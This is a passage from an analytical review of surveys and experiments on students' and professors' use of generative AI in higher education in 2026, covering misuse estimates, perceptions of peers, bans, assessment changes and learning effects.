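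Use is also high elsewhere. According to Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI's growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026), Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 4,000 American students and found that 57% used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, while 13% never used it. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) covered 27,284 students and 18,114 faculty members in 35 countries, and found that 88% of students used AI globally but only 65% did in the United States and Canada. The global figure is higher than those for three of the four regions, so it must depend heavily on the fourth, Latin America, where 92% of students used AI.

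In January 2023, about 61% of students in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States said they would use ChatGPT in the next term. The UK survey's 2024 edition, published about a year later, found that 66% of undergraduates had used AI for some purpose. The stated intentions were therefore close to reported AI use in the first year but far below it after that. However, the surveys covered different groups, and the 2023 sample included school pupils. Nobody followed the original respondents to see whether the students who said they would use ChatGPT were the ones who did.

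Most of this use is not obviously cheating. For assessed work, 61% of the UK students had asked AI to explain concepts and 49% had used it to summarise an article. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into their work, up from 3% in the 2024 edition, and 15% thought doing so was acceptable.

### How many students misuse it

In the largest study of misuse, published in *Science*, Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 American undergraduates in spring 2024. According to Kapoor, about two-thirds had used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. That is at least 6% of all respondents.

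Chirikov's team used indirect questioning, which estimates how common a behaviour is without anyone having to admit to it. One form is the list experiment, in which researchers show one group a few harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.50 and 1.59, about 9% of people have probably done the sensitive thing, but the researchers can't tell which ones.

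Chirikov considers the estimate conservative, because students had to recognise that their use broke the rules. In Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026), Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University also note that the question asked about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work. A student who used AI to answer multiple-choice questions could truthfully say no. Chan and Brownell suggest this may explain why only 5% of biology students reported cheating, since large biology courses rely heavily on such questions.

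Chan and Brownell also call the data obsolete for current policy, because AI models improved greatly between the survey and its publication in May 2026. The 9% is best read as a minimum for early 2024. It is still far below the share of students who used AI at all, so readers should not treat the 74% who planned to use ChatGPT in 2023 as an estimate of future cheating.

Among students who used AI daily, 26% had cheated, compared with 7% of monthly users. Using AI every day may lead students to cheat, or students who are inclined to cheat may use AI more often. Chirikov says the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

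Chirikov's study also found that low-income students used AI less than others, whereas in the 2023 survey students from poor and working-class backgrounds were more likely to say they would use it. In the UK, Stephenson and Armstrong similarly found that 59% of students from households in higher occupational grades had used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from lower grades. Poorer students may have been unable to act on their intentions, but the results may also differ because the studies covered different countries and measured social position differently. Cost is unlikely to fully explain poorer students' lower use, because ChatGPT has a free version. Chirikov expects the gap to widen as companies release more expensive models.

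### What students believe about each other

For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) asked students about their own and their peers' use of AI. They surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College, 332 incoming Dartmouth students and a weighted national sample of 1,003 US college students. *Students Say They Don't Use AI in 'Harmful' Ways, but Their Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) gives these results for the national sample.

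| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% |
| Getting problem-set answers without trying to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Creating outlines | 35% | 50% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

The gap is widest for the uses that look most like cheating. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think some students are hiding their own misuse but will report other people's. Students may also overestimate how often their peers cheat.

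Students may instead have been thinking of the worst behaviour they had seen. If 8% of students copy and paste AI text, someone who knows the habits of eight randomly chosen classmates has a 1 − 0.92⁸, or 49%, chance of knowing at least one who does. That would produce a figure close to 50% without anyone lying or misjudging their peers. But if students had answered every question this way, nearly all of them would have said that their peers use AI to explain concepts, and only 58% did, so the explanation works only if misuse is more memorable than ordinary use.

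In the five-country survey, by contrast, 74% of students said they would use ChatGPT, but students guessed that a smaller share of their peers would. The results don't conflict, because the 2023 question covered any use in their studies, most of which carries little stigma. The questions also differed in form. Students in 2023 estimated the percentage of their peers who would use ChatGPT, while the 50% in 2026 is the share of students who said that their peers copied and pasted.

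Even mistaken beliefs about peers can influence behaviour. According to Dartmouth (2026), 39% of the national sample felt they had to use AI because their peers did. This is more direct evidence of social pressure than the 2023 survey's questions about norms provided. In the UK, only 14% of students said other students' use made them more likely to use AI, though they were choosing from a list of reasons.

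### Whether professors still treat AI use as plagiarism

No later survey appears to repeat the Abu Dhabi question about plagiarism. The closest large source is the Digital Education Council, which found that 77% of faculty had used AI in their teaching, up from 61% in 2025. The figure was 54% in the United States and Canada. A professor who uses AI to prepare slides may still forbid students to use it, so these figures are weak evidence about enforcement.

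The council also asked 3,174 faculty members who taught with AI to describe their approach. Of these, 35% said they helped students use it critically and responsibly, 35% said they decided carefully where it was appropriate, and 20% said they actively integrated it into their teaching. The remaining 10% were sceptical or undecided.

About 31% of faculty would treat all student use of AI as plagiarism if that group consisted of the 23% who did not teach with AI and the 10% of the remaining 77% who were sceptical or undecided. This estimate is rough, because professors in the other groups might also ban AI from assignments. Still, it suggests that the 69% in Abu Dhabi who planned to treat the use of ChatGPT as plagiarism do not represent faculty opinion in 2026. Many professors now seem to allow some uses and forbid others.

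Professors still worry about AI. In the council's survey, 73% believed that students used it at the expense of developing their own skills. AAC&U and Elon University's *The AI Challenge* (2026) reports that 95% of 1,057 American faculty members expected AI to increase students' overreliance on AI tools. College Board (2026) surveyed more than 3,000 faculty members, and 74% reported that students were using AI to write essays.

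Professors also find it hard to tell how students are using AI. In *Still emerging*, Song (2026) surveyed staff and students at one institution and found that students were more positive than staff about AI's benefits. Staff expertise varied so much that many would have had difficulty recognising educationally appropriate uses of AI, or knowing how much students were using it in those ways.

### Why students keep quiet

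The authors predicted that students would hide their use of ChatGPT from professors who punished it. Unclear rules may also encourage silence. In *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI*, Söken (2026) argues that students avoid discussing AI with instructors because asking whether something is allowed can sound like a confession. One student told Söken that people used AI "on the down low" because they feared a teacher would call it cheating. Söken's article is an opinion piece and does not show how common such secrecy is.

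Its explanation is plausible, because many students don't know the rules. The Digital Education Council reports that 57% of students found the guidance on AI in their assessments inadequate. Such a student may hide AI use that the professor would have allowed. Clearer policies could therefore reduce secrecy without permitting anything new, which supports Rahwan and Zaki's call for integrity policies.

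Students who follow the rules also have reason to be anxious. In the UK survey, 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who had never used AI for an assignment worried constantly that a detector would flag their work. Another said they avoided certain words in essays for the same reason.

These fears are reasonable because proving AI use is difficult. Chirikov notes that evidence is easier to collect in an ordinary plagiarism case, where a professor can often find the text the student copied. AI-generated text may have no original to find. Detectors have improved since 2023, but so have "humanizers", services that rewrite AI text to make it look human. Chirikov expects this contest to continue indefinitely.

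### What grades still show

There is less direct evidence on the claim that homework grades no longer show what students know. In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's national sample of US college students, 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair. Whitford (2026), in *Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics*, reports on a survey in which American faculty members said AI had reduced their confidence that students' work was authentic. Only 1,665 of the 100,296 people contacted responded, so professors with strong views may be overrepresented. Both surveys measure trust in grades, which can fall even if the grades remain accurate.

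Serrano, a professor at Brown University, gave a class an in-person exam. The Next Web's *'We cannot choose to become idiots'* concludes that "half the apparent knowledge" disappeared without AI. Time pressure or a harder exam could explain some of that loss, and the result comes from one class in one term, so it does not show that half of what students appear to know comes from AI.

### Bans and supervised exams

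The authors were right to doubt that bans would stop students from using AI. In the Gallup and Lumina poll, 53% of students said their institution discouraged or banned AI, while 87% used it at least occasionally. Even if the 13% who never used AI all attended those institutions, about three in four students there (40 out of every 53) still used it.

Restrictions may still have some effect. Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) concludes that schools' positions on AI influence how often students use it. The 53% figure combines bans with discouragement, so it doesn't measure how well an outright ban works.

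Some students might welcome a ban on AI. In a Digital Education Council survey, 43% of students in the United States and Canada strongly disagreed that they would be disappointed if their institution prohibited it. The Council reports that these students would support a ban, but that overstates the result, because a student who doesn't care either way could give the same answer.

Many universities have changed their assessments instead. In the UK survey, 65% of students agreed that assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Supervised exams make it much easier to know who did the work, but Chirikov argues against relying on them alone. They test only what students can do in a short, controlled session, whereas universities also teach skills that take sustained work, such as developing an argument or a program through many drafts. This argument differs from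 the 2023 paper's objection, which was about fairness to disadvantaged students.

In *Trained to stop learning*, Dickinson and Marshall (2026) report UK research concluding that assessment design, rather than AI policy, determined whether students used AI to learn or simply to produce work. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend setting some assessments without AI and others in which students are expected to use it. Universities could then check what students know and teach them to use the tools.

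### Whether integrating AI helps students learn

Experiments give some support to Rahwan and Zaki's advice. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without access to AI. The students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had been given access scored higher on both tests, though by less on the second.

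The benefit lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The experiment randomised only access to AI, so students who chose to use it as a tutor may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern still fits Rahwan's warning about total dependence.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported a larger trial of AI in real courses. Instructors first proposed a way to use AI in each course, and the researchers then randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait at least a term. Learning improved, but the instructors had designed these uses for their own courses, so the result does not imply that simply allowing ChatGPT would work as well.

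AI seems to have had more mixed results in ordinary courses. In the Digital Education Council's survey, 33% of students whose courses used AI said it improved their understanding or transformed how they learned. Another 42% found it only somewhat helpful, and 24% saw little benefit. These are students' impressions, and students can misjudge how much they have learned. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study of medical students in which those who used AI without feedback from lecturers scored lowest at diagnosis but were the most confident.

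The 19-university trial also ran into the problem that Ibrahim and colleagues had raised. To measure learning, the researchers needed assessments on which students verifiably could not use AI. A written ban or an honour code was not enough. They had not planned for this when they registered the trial because they had not expected students to use AI on the assessments.
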